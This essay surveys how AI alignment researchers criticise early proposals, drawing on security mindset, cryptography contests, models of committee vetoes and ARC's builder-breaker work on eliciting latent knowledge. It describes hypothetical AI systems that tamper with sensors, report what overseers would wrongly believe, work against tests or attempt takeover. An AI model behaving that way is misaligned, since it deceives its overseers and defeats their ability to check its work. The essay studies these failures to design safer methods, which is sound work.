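# Adversarial criticism and the generation of ideas in AI safety research

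## Criticism of early ideas in AI safety research

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Alignment researchers often respond to a new proposal by looking for a situation in which it would fail, and if they find one, they expect the author to change the proposal or drop it. Much of this criticism comes before anyone has worked the idea out in detail or tried it. It can save researchers months of work on a method that would never have succeeded, but it can also end work on one that needed those months to become workable. Researchers disagree about how often each happens.

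Much of the criticism is public. On LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, users post ideas and criticise one another's in the comments. The Alignment Forum, a linked site, carries more technical posts by alignment researchers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and ran a prize for solutions. The problem is how to train a model to report the information it has, even where humans cannot check the answer. ARC's researchers criticise early ideas using the builder-breaker method, in which the builder proposes an algorithm and the breaker describes a case where it fails.

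### Argument in place of experiment

Alignment researchers run many experiments on existing models, but many of their proposals concern systems that nobody has built, especially artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. Testing a method on a weaker system may reveal little about how it would behave on a stronger one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods from the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. New proposals often start as conceptual research, where people disagree about whether a method would work and no measurement settles the disagreement.

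Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents doing alignment research could produce persuasive but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if no agent intends sabotage, because many of the tasks are hard to supervise. People who judge one another's arguments on a forum face some of the same difficulty, so bad arguments can survive there for a long time.

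The main argument for harshness starts from the consequences of a mistake. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote of a "first critical try" at alignment, meaning the first time an AI runs at a level of ability where a misaligned system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the error. He returned to the point in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. One of his engineering examples is the Viking 1 Mars lander, whose designers had foreseen that it might need repairs and built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update intended to fix its battery management overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no further corrections. Yudkowsky argues that every AI experiment people can survive involves a system that could not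 have killed them, so a method may pass all such experiments and then fail on the first system that could. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to test whether to trust them with a billion, which he considers a poor test.

Yudkowsky also thinks that most early ideas in a young science are wrong, and he expects the first dozen proposals for a poorly understood problem to fail once conditions get hard. If so, a critic who rejects nearly everything will nearly always be right. But one of his own examples complicates this lesson. For decades most neural networks used a complicated function called the sigmoid at each unit, until researchers found, validated and spread a far simpler one, max(x, 0), which works much better. Because good ideas in that field were rare and slow to catch on, losing one would be a serious setback.

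In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith accepts that there may be a first critical try, which he ties to the first point at which AIs could disempower all humans if they chose to. But researchers can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI trying to take over. He also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, which engineers prepared for in less dangerous settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. On his account, the worry about AI is that no sufficiently similar safe setting may exist, perhaps because the AIs would be working against the tests.

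The dispute over how harshly to criticize early ideas depends on how much of what researchers learn from weaker AI systems will apply to stronger ones. If a lot applies, experiments will catch many of the errors that critics miss, and critics can go easy on a sketch. If little does, researchers will have to rely mostly on argument. Even then, the danger of having only one try is a reason for severe scrutiny at some point before anyone relies on a method, but does not by itself require that scrutiny as soon as someone posts the idea. The reasons for criticizing ideas early are more practical. Researchers have little time to spend on dead ends, and they are bad at seeing the flaws in their own designs.

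### Security mindset

Both of those reasons have a long history in computer security, and alignment researchers borrowed much of their attitude to criticism from that field. *The Security Mindset*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008), describes a habit of looking at any system and seeing how someone could make it fail. Schneier recalled a toy ant farm that came without ants but with a card the buyer could fill in to have the company mail them. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, while Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. The Alignment Forum's topic page *Security Mindset*, last edited by abramdemski in 2022, reproduces the story.

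Yudkowsky developed the idea in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. It begins with a program that takes one kilobyte of input and so has roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, random inputs arriving at a billion a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one deliberately. Yudkowsky thinks the search for a bad input matters more than the searcher's malice. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined, and he thinks a powerful AI would be such a process.

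The dialogue then splits the skill in two. Ordinary paranoia consists of imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer worried that an intruder will read the file of users' passwords encrypts the file and hides the key. If someone asks her to try harder, she may hide seven keys in seven places. Security mindset also includes the deeper skill of guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions. A programmer who has it asks why the computer needs to be able to recover the passwords at all, and stores only a one-way hash of each, a scrambled value that can confirm a password but cannot be used to log in. Her design no longer relies on the assumption that an intruder won't find the keys, whereas hiding more keys only adds defences around that assumption.

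Security mindset explains why alignment critics take far-fetched counterexamples so seriously. Companies used to send automated email from addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, some containing bank statements. An ordinary paranoid would have judged that attack unlikely and moved on. To someone with security mindset, the possibility of the attack shows that a belief about the system is false, and the same false belief may lead to other failures. When someone told Yudkowsky that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very fast overnight, he replied that a safe design should not depend on that guess. The AI should measure its improvement and, past a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer approves. In the sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), he discusses systems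 so new that their builders have no best practices to look up.

Cryptography, where people have practised this way of thinking for decades, offers better evidence that it picks out good alignment proposals. A fictional dialogue is not evidence of that. Cryptographers trust a cipher after skilled people have spent years failing to break it. The inventor's own failure to break it counts for almost nothing, because anyone can create an algorithm "that he himself can't break" (Schneier, 1998, *Crypto-Gram*). Schneier was then seeing about two new ciphers a week from amateurs, and thought the odds of any of them being secure were slim. His team spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Twofish, their own cipher.

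Twofish was entered in a contest that shows the method at its best. In August 1998 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was choosing a new encryption standard, opened 15 candidate ciphers to public attack. According to *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999), cryptographers submitted 28 papers for the conference that followed, and the public sent in 56 sets of comments. Researchers reported major attacks on five ciphers. NIST kept five finalists, including Twofish, and dropped the remaining five although nobody had found a major attack on them. It cautioned that leaving a cipher out was not necessarily a judgement on its quality. Losing some good ciphers was acceptable because NIST needed only one.

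Alignment research differs from this contest in at least two ways. Others can check a reported break of a cipher, and NIST itself verified the attacks on two of the candidates. A counterexample to an alignment proposal is usually a story about a future system, and people can argue for years over whether it is plausible. The entrants had also submitted full specifications and working code before the attacks began, so the contest is a better precedent for severe criticism of a finished design than for instant criticism of a sketch. Cryptography does have a precedent for earlier criticism in IPSec, a protocol for securing internet traffic. It faced public scrutiny from the start, and the people who proposed changes kept going after each break. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, writes that most good systems became good through cycles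 of breaking and fixing.

### What early criticism can destroy

In *Butterfly Ideas*, the LessWrong author Elizabeth argued that very few ideas are ready for adversarial criticism at first, and that many die if they are not sheltered from it for a while. The post compares premature criticism to crushing a butterfly and then holding up the remains as proof that butterflies cannot fly. Elizabeth suggests labeling an idea a "butterfly" before describing it, so that friends can help explore it without seeming to endorse it.

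False rejection means discarding an idea that would have become workable. *My supervillain origin story*, a researcher's memoir, describes how the writer and a colleague nearly rejected a correct paper. They thought they had found a counterexample and were halfway through an email telling its authors that the paper was wrong. They looked through it once more and found the same counterexample near the end, with an explanation of how an earlier assumption ruled it out. The paper later helped both of them refine their own research. Because it was finished, it already answered their objection, whereas the author of a sketch may not yet have found the assumption needed to do so.

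False acceptance means keeping an idea that does not work. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post *Schneier's Law* (2011), Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, invented a cipher at college that he considered brilliant. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in breaking ciphers. A competent critic would have shown him within an hour that the cipher was weak.

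Deterrence is the loss of ideas that people never state because they expect criticism. Elizabeth almost never discusses butterfly ideas on the public internet, where people tend to read with half their attention and respond to a simplified version. Elizabeth publishes only the most defensible part. Deterrence is hard to measure because critics never see the lost ideas, some of which are bad. Schneier repeats a story about an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer new versions of a broken cipher. The cryptographer laid out three envelopes, each containing an attack, and told the amateur to read one and stay away until he had found the other two. The amateur never came back. Cryptography may have lost someone who would have become good later, though Schneier's figures on amateur ciphers suggest that it lost very little.

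Shielding early ideas from criticism also has drawbacks. Elizabeth once began to argue against a friend's plan, but stopped when the friend protested and talked it through at length instead. Within a week, the evidence had confirmed all of Elizabeth's original objections. Elizabeth valued what the conversation revealed about the friend, but said it took a lot of effort and would not have done it for anyone less close. Strangers on a forum have much less reason to be so patient.

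### Four things that "adversarial" can mean

People who complain about or defend adversarial criticism may be talking about any of four things. One is how strict the standard is. Under a worst-case standard, critics set a proposal aside once they find any plausible way it could fail, however unlikely. Under a looser standard, they consider whether failure is likely. Another is timing, since critics can apply the same strict test on the first day or after six months of development. The programmer Emmett Shear wrote in a comment on Schneier's essay that he could not build things and look for ways to break them on the same day. He was describing only his own experience, and he objected to the timing, not the standard.

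The tone of a criticism affects its verdict less than people tend to assume. The email in *My supervillain origin story* was polite, but it would still have called a correct paper wrong. Tone probably does more to deter later authors, because it shapes what they expect.

Critics also differ in whether they help to repair the idea. The cryptographer with the three envelopes had stopped helping, while IPSec's critics broke proposals that others then modified. Helping with repairs is usually kinder, but it can lead people to accept a flawed idea. Schneier had a client with no training in cryptography who wanted to design his own cipher. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. It failed to break the fourth in the 40 hours that the contract allowed, and the client was delighted. Schneier thought him in a way worse off than before, since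 he now had a cipher with no obvious flaw and a written analysis to show buyers, and nobody was likely to examine it closely again. An alignment proposal that its author patches after every objection can end up in the same position, fitted to the objections its critics happened to raise.

A group can make these choices independently of one another. It could keep a worst-case standard but wait a month before applying it, or criticise at once and stay to help. Evidence that rudeness drives people away is therefore of little use in judging whether the standard is too strict.

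### Kinds of evidence

Nobody appears to have tested the effect of harsh criticism directly, by giving the same early alignment proposals to harsh and gentle critics and waiting to see which ones became workable. The existing evidence is less direct. Researchers can use formal models to calculate how many good ideas a given amount of criticism would eliminate, but they have to assume how common good ideas are and how often critics err. The written record of builder-breaker research shows what ARC's researchers discarded and why, but there is no comparison group that worked differently. Contest results show how many entries survived attack, but not whether a losing entry would have become workable, because the judges applied the standard that is in dispute.

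Forum users and moderators can describe how criticism affected them, though the people it drove away are the least likely to report their experience. The later history of a proposal can show that critics were wrong to reject it, but only if somebody ignored them and kept working on it. Laboratory experiments on brainstorming and assigned critics allow controlled comparisons, but usually involve short tasks very different from alignment research. Studies of peer review and grant selection follow real research for years, but the reviewers mostly judge finished papers and full applications, and seldom see an idea in its first week.

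## Models of how criticism affects the supply and selection of ideas

Some simple arithmetic shows what the effect of harsh criticism depends on. Suppose researchers state N ideas, of which a share p is workable, meaning that the idea would become a working method if somebody developed it. Critics reject a share s of the bad ideas and a share f of the workable ones. The survivors are then

- N·p·(1−f) workable ideas, and
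- N·(1−p)·(1−s) bad ones.

The rate of false rejection is f, and the rate of false acceptance is 1−s.

In an example with invented numbers, five of 100 ideas are workable. Mild critics reject 60% of the bad ideas and 10% of the workable ones, which leaves an average of 4.5 workable ideas among 42.5. Harsh critics reject 95% of the bad ideas and 40% of the workable ones, which leaves an average of 3 workable ideas among 7.75. If the expectation of harsh criticism also stops people from stating a third of all ideas, 2 workable ideas remain among about 5.2.

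Someone then has to test the surviving ideas. In the table below, each test is run on one surviving idea, chosen at random, and shows for certain whether that idea works.

| | Workable ideas left | Bad ideas left | Workable ideas found with 5 tests | Workable ideas found with 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild criticism | 4.5 | 38 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Harsh criticism | 3 | 4.75 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Harsh criticism that deters a third of ideas | 2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2 |

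If researchers can run only five tests, they find more than three times as many workable ideas under harsh criticism as under mild criticism, because under mild criticism most of the tests go to bad ideas. If they can run 50, they can test every idea that survives, and they find more workable ideas under mild criticism because it rejects fewer ideas. The two policies yield the same number of workable ideas at about 19 tests if harshness deters people, and at about 28 if it does not.

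Deterrence does not lower the figures in the five-test column, because it removes good and bad ideas in equal proportion and leaves enough to fill the five places. When tests are scarce, the result depends on (1−f)/(1−s), which is how many times likelier a workable idea is to survive than a bad one. This ratio is 2.25 for the mild critics and 12 for the harsh ones. Leaving deterrence aside, harsh critics who reject 95% of bad ideas could reject almost 89% of workable ones before the mild critics overtook them at five tests. Harsh critics help only if they can tell workable ideas from bad ones, since rejecting 95% of both shortens the list without raising the proportion of workable ideas.

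The effect of criticism also depends on how many ideas there are. If researchers state 1,000 ideas and can still run only 50 tests, they find about 5 workable ideas under mild criticism and about 19 under harsh criticism, even though harsh criticism deters a third of the ideas. Scientific journals may be approaching a similar situation. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models how the quality of accepted papers falls as submissions grow, and discusses AI as a cause of further growth.

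Real tests of alignment ideas are less conclusive than the ones in the table, and each might take one researcher six months.

### Which ideas deterrence removes

The example assumed that harsh criticism suppresses workable and bad ideas equally. Economists who model journals often expect deterrence to affect mainly the bad ones. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (Mu, 2025) describes a simple case in which authors already have papers of high or low quality. A journal can set its submission fee just high enough that submitting a low-quality paper is not worthwhile, so it receives only good papers. Mu's own model has no submission fee but lets authors challenge a rejection at a cost, which also helps separate good papers from bad ones. An alignment researcher who expects a hostile comment thread faces a similar deterrent in the time and embarrassment it would involve.

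This kind of sorting requires authors to know roughly how good their work is. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) models authors who get an imperfect signal of their paper's quality and decide whether to submit it, and whether to try again after a rejection. More accurate reviewing generally improves their choices once the acceptance threshold is high enough, and self-selection has a stronger effect when authors can judge their own papers well. When their signals are noisy, some authors with weak papers submit once to see what the reviewers think, and give up only after several negative reviews. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* describes a feedback loop in which inaccurate reviewing encourages people to submit weaker papers, the extra load makes reviews worse, and worse reviews encourage still more weak papers.

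Alignment researchers are probably poor judges of their own new proposals, for the same reason that cryptographers give little weight to an inventor's failure to break his own cipher. Defending an idea against criticism may also take more effort for good ideas than for bad ones, if the good ones are harder to explain. In *Butterfly Ideas*, Elizabeth favors keeping early ideas off the public internet because they depend on context and nuance, and on intuitions that the author cannot yet put into words. She is worried about unfinished ideas, and some of those will be the original ones.

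The example can cover both possibilities. Suppose harsh criticism still silences a third of all ideas. If all the silenced ideas are bad, about 6 ideas survive, 3 of them workable, and five tests find an average of 2.5 workable ones. If the silenced third includes three of the five workable ideas, only 1.2 workable ideas survive. That is still more than mild criticism would find with five tests, but little more than a quarter of what it would find with 50.

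High standards can silence people even when nobody is rude. In *Babble & Prune Thoughts*, abramdemski (2020) describes opening a Twitter account, posting freely while nobody was reading, and then posting less and less as followers arrived and there seemed to be something at stake. According to the post, the same thing happened on LessWrong. The front page became so good that people hesitated to post there, so the site added a discussion section. When that also became too good, users started open threads inside it.

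### Repair

A critic's objection can also lead the author to fix the idea. In the example, assuming no deterrence, the harsh critics reject about 90 bad ideas and only 2 workable ones. If authors use the objections to turn 2% of those bad ideas into workable ones, they gain 1.8 ideas, which nearly replaces the 2 lost. Because bad ideas are so much more common, a low rate of repair can outweigh a high rate of false rejection.

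Repairing an idea can satisfy its critics without making the idea work. This happened to Schneier's client, whose fourth cipher survived only because the contract ended. If authors patch 10% of the rejected bad ideas in this way, the list of survivors grows from about 8 to about 17, and five tests then yield an average of 0.9 workable ideas instead of 1.9.

Some data on published science fit the hopeful view of criticism. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, found that *Nature Communications* papers that received stronger criticism and needed more revision later had higher citation impact. The criticism may have improved those papers, or reviewers may have criticized the papers with the most important claims most strongly. The study covers only accepted papers, so it cannot show how many good papers the same reviewers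 kept out of the journal.

### When any one critic can sink a proposal

So far the critics have acted as a single filter. But on a forum, or in a research group that uses a worst-case standard, several people look at the same idea, and one convincing objection may be enough to end it. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how such arrangements affect errors by comparing two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every judge in a chain approves it, while in a polyarchy one judge's approval is enough.

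Suppose each of two judges approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and the judges err independently. If both must approve a project, 64% of good projects (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3) pass. If approval from either judge is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones pass. The judges are equally accurate under both rules, but requiring both approvals produces fewer false acceptances and more false rejections than requiring only one.

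A norm that lets any critic reject a proposal puts the critics in series, so each proposal must pass all of them. Five judges like these would pass 33% of good projects and about 0.2% of bad ones. After that, almost no bad projects are left, so each further judge mostly removes good ones. Even careful critics cause this problem if there are enough of them. Twenty critics who each wrongly reject only 5% of workable ideas will together reject 64% of them.

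Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size that require any number of approvals. Let g be the share of good projects that a judge approves and b the share of bad ones. Let β be the number of bad projects for each good one, multiplied by the loss from accepting a bad project and divided by the gain from accepting a good one. Requiring all n judges to approve is the best rule only if

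β ≥ [(1−g)/(1−b)] · (g/b)ⁿ⁻¹.

With the 80% and 30% judges, the right-hand side is 0.76 for two judges and 2.0 for three, and each additional judge multiplies it by 2.67. If 5% of ideas are workable, there are 19 bad ones for each workable one, and ten judges should each have a veto only if accepting a bad idea does about 100 times as much harm as accepting a workable one does good.

The right ratio depends on what acceptance means. If it means relying on a method to control a superintelligence, as in Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try, a ratio of 100 may be too low. If it means that somebody spends another month on the idea, the loss is a month. If that month is worth a twentieth as much as a workable idea, β is 0.95, and giving even three judges a veto each is too strict. The model therefore supports letting many people veto the final design but few people veto a sketch.

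Voting would do better than either extreme if enough judges were available. If eleven of the same judges have one vote each and six approvals are enough, they pass 99% of good projects and 8% of bad ones. If any of the eleven could veto a project, they would pass only 9% of the good ones. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a large enough committee with the right threshold would make almost no mistakes, and that such committees are not seen because of the cost of all that judging. A hierarchy saves effort where most projects are bad, because the later judges see only what the earlier ones approved. Letting the first good objection rule out an idea may appeal to alignment researchers partly because they have little time to spare for one another's ideas.

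Some evidence suggests that real organisations behave as the model predicts. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) used more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 American mutual funds. In some funds the managers had to agree on a purchase, in others any manager could buy alone, and the rest had a single manager. Funds whose managers could buy alone bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, against 16 where they had to agree, and they missed fewer good stocks but bought more bad ones. When Csaszar added the two kinds of error together, no structure did detectably better than picking stocks at random. Structure changed which mistakes the funds made but did not reduce the total. Hardly any fund changed its structure during the study, so other differences between the funds could explain part of the result, though Csaszar controlled for several. Stock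 returns also soon show who was right, which rarely happens with alignment proposals.

The model assumes that judges report only yes or no. This fits public criticism badly, because a critic on a forum gives reasons that anyone can examine. If people can check an objection, a veto does much less harm, because they will reject a mistaken one. This safeguard is weaker for alignment proposals than for ciphers. When readers cannot agree whether a counterexample is plausible, the group may end up doing something close to counting vetoes.

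The model also assumes that critics err independently. But critics who have read the same essays and worry about the same kinds of failure will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, adding more critics would neither catch more bad ideas nor reject more workable ones.

Biases that reviewers share also limit a more optimistic model of early screening. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes reviewing scientific papers in stages. In its simulations, an early gate as reliable as one full review removes only 0.3% of the papers in the top 0.5% for quality. When the gate is eight times as noisy, the system still accepts 93.4% of those papers, compared with 98% under current practice. A quick early judgement can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still lose few of the best papers. But the model leaves out shared biases, and all the readers of a new approach to alignment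 might well be prejudiced against it in the same way.

### Generating first and criticising later

Some LessWrong writers think authors filter their own ideas too strictly before publishing them. alkjash (2018), in *Prune*, describes thinking as a contest between "babble", which generates many low-quality possibilities almost at random, and "prune", which filters them. To pass the filter, a thought has to get through several gates in a row: it must become conscious, overcome the person's reluctance to say it aloud, seem worth writing down, and seem fit to publish. In alkjash's view there are too many gates and each is too strict, so almost no thoughts reach the later ones. This is Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy within one person. Even if each of four gates let through 80% of good thoughts, only 41% would reach the public. alkjash recommends relaxing the gates one at a time, starting with the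 first, and making the steps between them smaller, for example by muttering thoughts aloud when alone.

On this view, a harsh forum does harm before anyone posts, because people who expect an attack filter their own ideas more strictly. This is an argument for generating ideas first and criticising them later. A commenter on *Butterfly Ideas* recommends the same order, and suggests that people create and criticise by different mental procedures that mix badly. Elizabeth gives the example of the essay *Power Buys You Distance From The Crime*. An early version drew a lot of shouting in public, which made it harder to think. Later, when the idea was ready, a combative argument with the alignment researcher John Wentworth improved it.

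Elizabeth would let critics, as well as authors, be vague. At a start-up where Elizabeth once worked, staff had a keyword for raising a vague worry without having to justify it. Problems came up sooner as a result, including some that would have made a project fail and others that were only misunderstandings. Requiring a complete argument from critics but not from authors would lose early warnings of this kind.

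In reply, abramdemski argued that better babble does not require less prune. Simply opening the gates may work at first and then lead to a backlash, because whatever made the person close them is still there. abramdemski wanted a more informative filter that identifies what is wrong with an idea, such as parts that do not fit together. Authors can protect themselves by labelling a post as a rough thought, which leaves the standard for other posts unchanged. alkjash, who had wanted such labels gone, mostly agreed, but added that for someone whose own filter had been extreme, opening the gates had brought only good results.

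Criticism may also be a source of ideas. When a critic explains why a proposal fails, the author learns a condition that the next proposal has to meet and can stop generating ideas that violate it. The discussion under another comment on *Butterfly Ideas* includes Richard Feynman's recollection of a wartime committee that was helping to decide how to separate uranium for the Manhattan Project. Its members, among them Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, disagreed with one another. Each raised a new consideration while remembering what the others had said, and at the end the chairman concluded that Compton's argument was the best. Feynman was shocked that nobody had needed to make a point three times. The story shows that open disagreement can work well from an early stage, but not that it usually does, because the members were exceptional scientists working together on one urgent problem.

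In the worked example, this benefit would raise p, the share of ideas that are workable, in the next round. If learning from harsh criticism doubles p from 5% to 10%, then 6 of the next 100 ideas are workable and survive harsh criticism, compared with 4.5 under mild criticism without that learning. If harsh criticism still deters a third of all ideas, the 6 fall to 4, and p would have to rise above 11% for harsh criticism to do better than mild criticism when 50 ideas can be tested.

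### What the evidence would have to measure

Choosing between mild and harsh criticism of alignment ideas would take estimates of at least these quantities:

- how many proposals researchers have the time to develop and test, compared with how many people state;
- what share of early proposals is workable;
- how often critics reject bad ideas and workable ones, and how far their errors coincide;
- how many ideas people keep to themselves, and whether those are better or worse than the ones they post;
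- how often an objection leads to a real repair, to a patch that only hides the flaw, or to a better idea later.

The number of tests is probably the easiest to estimate, since it depends mostly on how many researchers there are and how long they spend on each idea. The rate of false rejection is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how the ideas people dropped would have turned out.

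## The builder-breaker method in practice

In December 2021, ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which works through one proposal after another for getting a model to report what it knows and describes a case in which each one fails. Researchers seldom publish the ideas they dropped, let alone their reasons for dropping them, but ARC wrote this report partly to show other people how it does research.

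The running example is SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery in which an AI protects a diamond from thieves. The core of the AI is a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the footage. They would therefore rate a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake as highly as a plan that stops the thief.

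Extra cameras might help for a while, but ARC did not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI could find ways around them, so it looked inside the predictor. If the predictor correctly predicts what a camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, information about the tampering must be somewhere in its calculations, and this information is the latent knowledge. ARC would attach a "reporter" to the predictor, a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

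Training could produce a good reporter or a bad one. The good one, the direct translator, converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and checks whether it is in the vault. The bad one, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two give the same answers wherever people would judge correctly, but where the footage would fool people, the human simulator tells them that the diamond is safe.

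### The rules of a round

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game in which each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer the training questions.
3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
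5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the breaker wins, the builder has to find a new strategy; otherwise, the breaker looks for another counterexample. ARC hoped to finish with either a strategy that worked on paper and was ready for experiments, or a test case on which every strategy failed and which made the researchers doubt that ELK was possible.

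In the fifth step, the builder can call the breaker's story implausible only by finding a contradiction in it, not because it seems unlikely. Most of ARC's test cases assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. ARC expects real AI systems to be much messier and does not think people reason this way either. But nothing rules out such minds, so a strategy that fails for them still counts as a failure.

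The breaker's counterexample has to meet three conditions. First, the model must understand the question, which it probably does if it can predict how people would answer many kinds of hypothetical questions about the same words. Second, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, so the question should concern something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the case should be a clear example of tampering. Third, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

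These conditions protect the builder from criticism that could otherwise end any proposal. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, but merely doubting that a neural network can "know" anything does not count as a counterexample. ARC will therefore reject a proposal because of an unlikely scenario, but is lenient when the scenario is ambiguous.

### Four proposals and what broke them

The simplest proposal is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that it will also answer harder ones honestly. During training, a weak AI would run the vault so that people could follow everything it did and notice any attempt at tampering. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on and translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer. But the human simulator also answers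 every training question correctly, so the data give no reason to expect one reporter over the other. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it repeats the mistake. The builder now knew that the data lacked cases where someone watching would be wrong and the label would still be right.

To get such cases, the builder next asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. The observers think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of those, and conclude that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it. The breaker replies with a better simulator that checks for all hundred flaws. It goes wrong only when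 the predictor has also missed the trick, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so training still cannot separate them. The operator's tricks all relied on ideas that the observers could have understood. After training, a much more capable AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the simulator would report nothing unusual.

The next proposal extends human understanding by having AI assistants speed up science until people know enough to run the vault in ways nobody today could follow. Researchers already had schemes for training trustworthy assistants. In debate, AIs argue against each other before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person solves hard problems by splitting them into pieces for copies of an AI, and a new AI learns from the result. Nobody had fully worked out these schemes, but ARC assumed they would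 succeed, to see whether anything else would go wrong.

The breaker replies that neural networks may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than science can. They learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its predictions. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. It suggests that the explanations could well make training require much more computation. ARC's terms for ELK allow only a little more computation than developers would need to train a model without such safeguards. Within that limit, the assistants might not teach people everything the predictor had learned, and the reporter could then simulate the best-informed human that the limit allowed.

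That counterexample would be much weaker if developers were willing to pay more. A reader asked whether ARC considered the problem solved without the limit on cost. The reply was a guess that AI-assisted science would still fall short, at least without a lot more work, but that the counterexamples became less obvious and "weirder". The limit may therefore have ruled out an approach that a cautious, well-funded developer could have used.

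If gradient descent can learn with so little computation, people might use it on their own beliefs. In imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to a person's model of the world that would let that person make the best predictions. This might match the predictor's knowledge with a similar amount of computation. But the model that predicts best may not contain anything called a diamond. It might describe only atoms, or rely on patterns for which humans have no concept. Someone who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to label it. This problem is called an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a mind uses to describe the world.

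"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" did not treat the mismatch between an AI's model of the world and ours as fatal. Suppose aliens simulating our universe gave us their program, including the part that turns it into a video of us walking about. Discovering the program's rules from scratch might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but with the program in hand we might need only a few years to work out which parts of it corresponded to us. The report had no general method for recognising the right correspondence, and without one the problem of choosing between a translator and a simulator remained. It called the narrower problem of finding this correspondence "ontology identification", and was unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

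All four proposals tried to improve the training data, and the authors concluded that better data would not be enough. They then considered penalizing the way a reporter works. One penalty was on computing time, because a direct translator might reuse calculations the predictor had already made, while a human simulator has to reason its way to an answer. The breaker objected that the reasoning needed during training might be easy. The authors thought this counterexample left more hope than any earlier one, because somebody might devise training data that made the reasoning hard enough. Another penalty was for inconsistent answers across many slightly different situations. The authors called their own argument against it "very far from watertight". Their counterexamples varied a good deal in strength, but each was enough to make the builder look for another approach.

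The research was less orderly than the sequence of rounds suggests. Christiano came to ontology identification while worrying that gradient descent might produce an AI with its own goals. He considered imitative generalization as a remedy and ran into the mismatch there. The report is good evidence of why ARC thought each proposal would fail, but weaker evidence that each objection led directly to the next idea. It does show that objections gave the builder specific problems to solve, which could raise the share of later ideas that are workable. But none of the later proposals met the standard either, so we can't tell from the report whether that share rose.

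### Why ARC assumes the worst

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) never claimed that these failures would happen. It wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its public invitation to try the problem, that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Some of the optimists ARC had spoken to seemed to assume that the first proposal, training on easy questions, would work. A worst-case standard rules out that proposal whether or not the failures would happen in practice.

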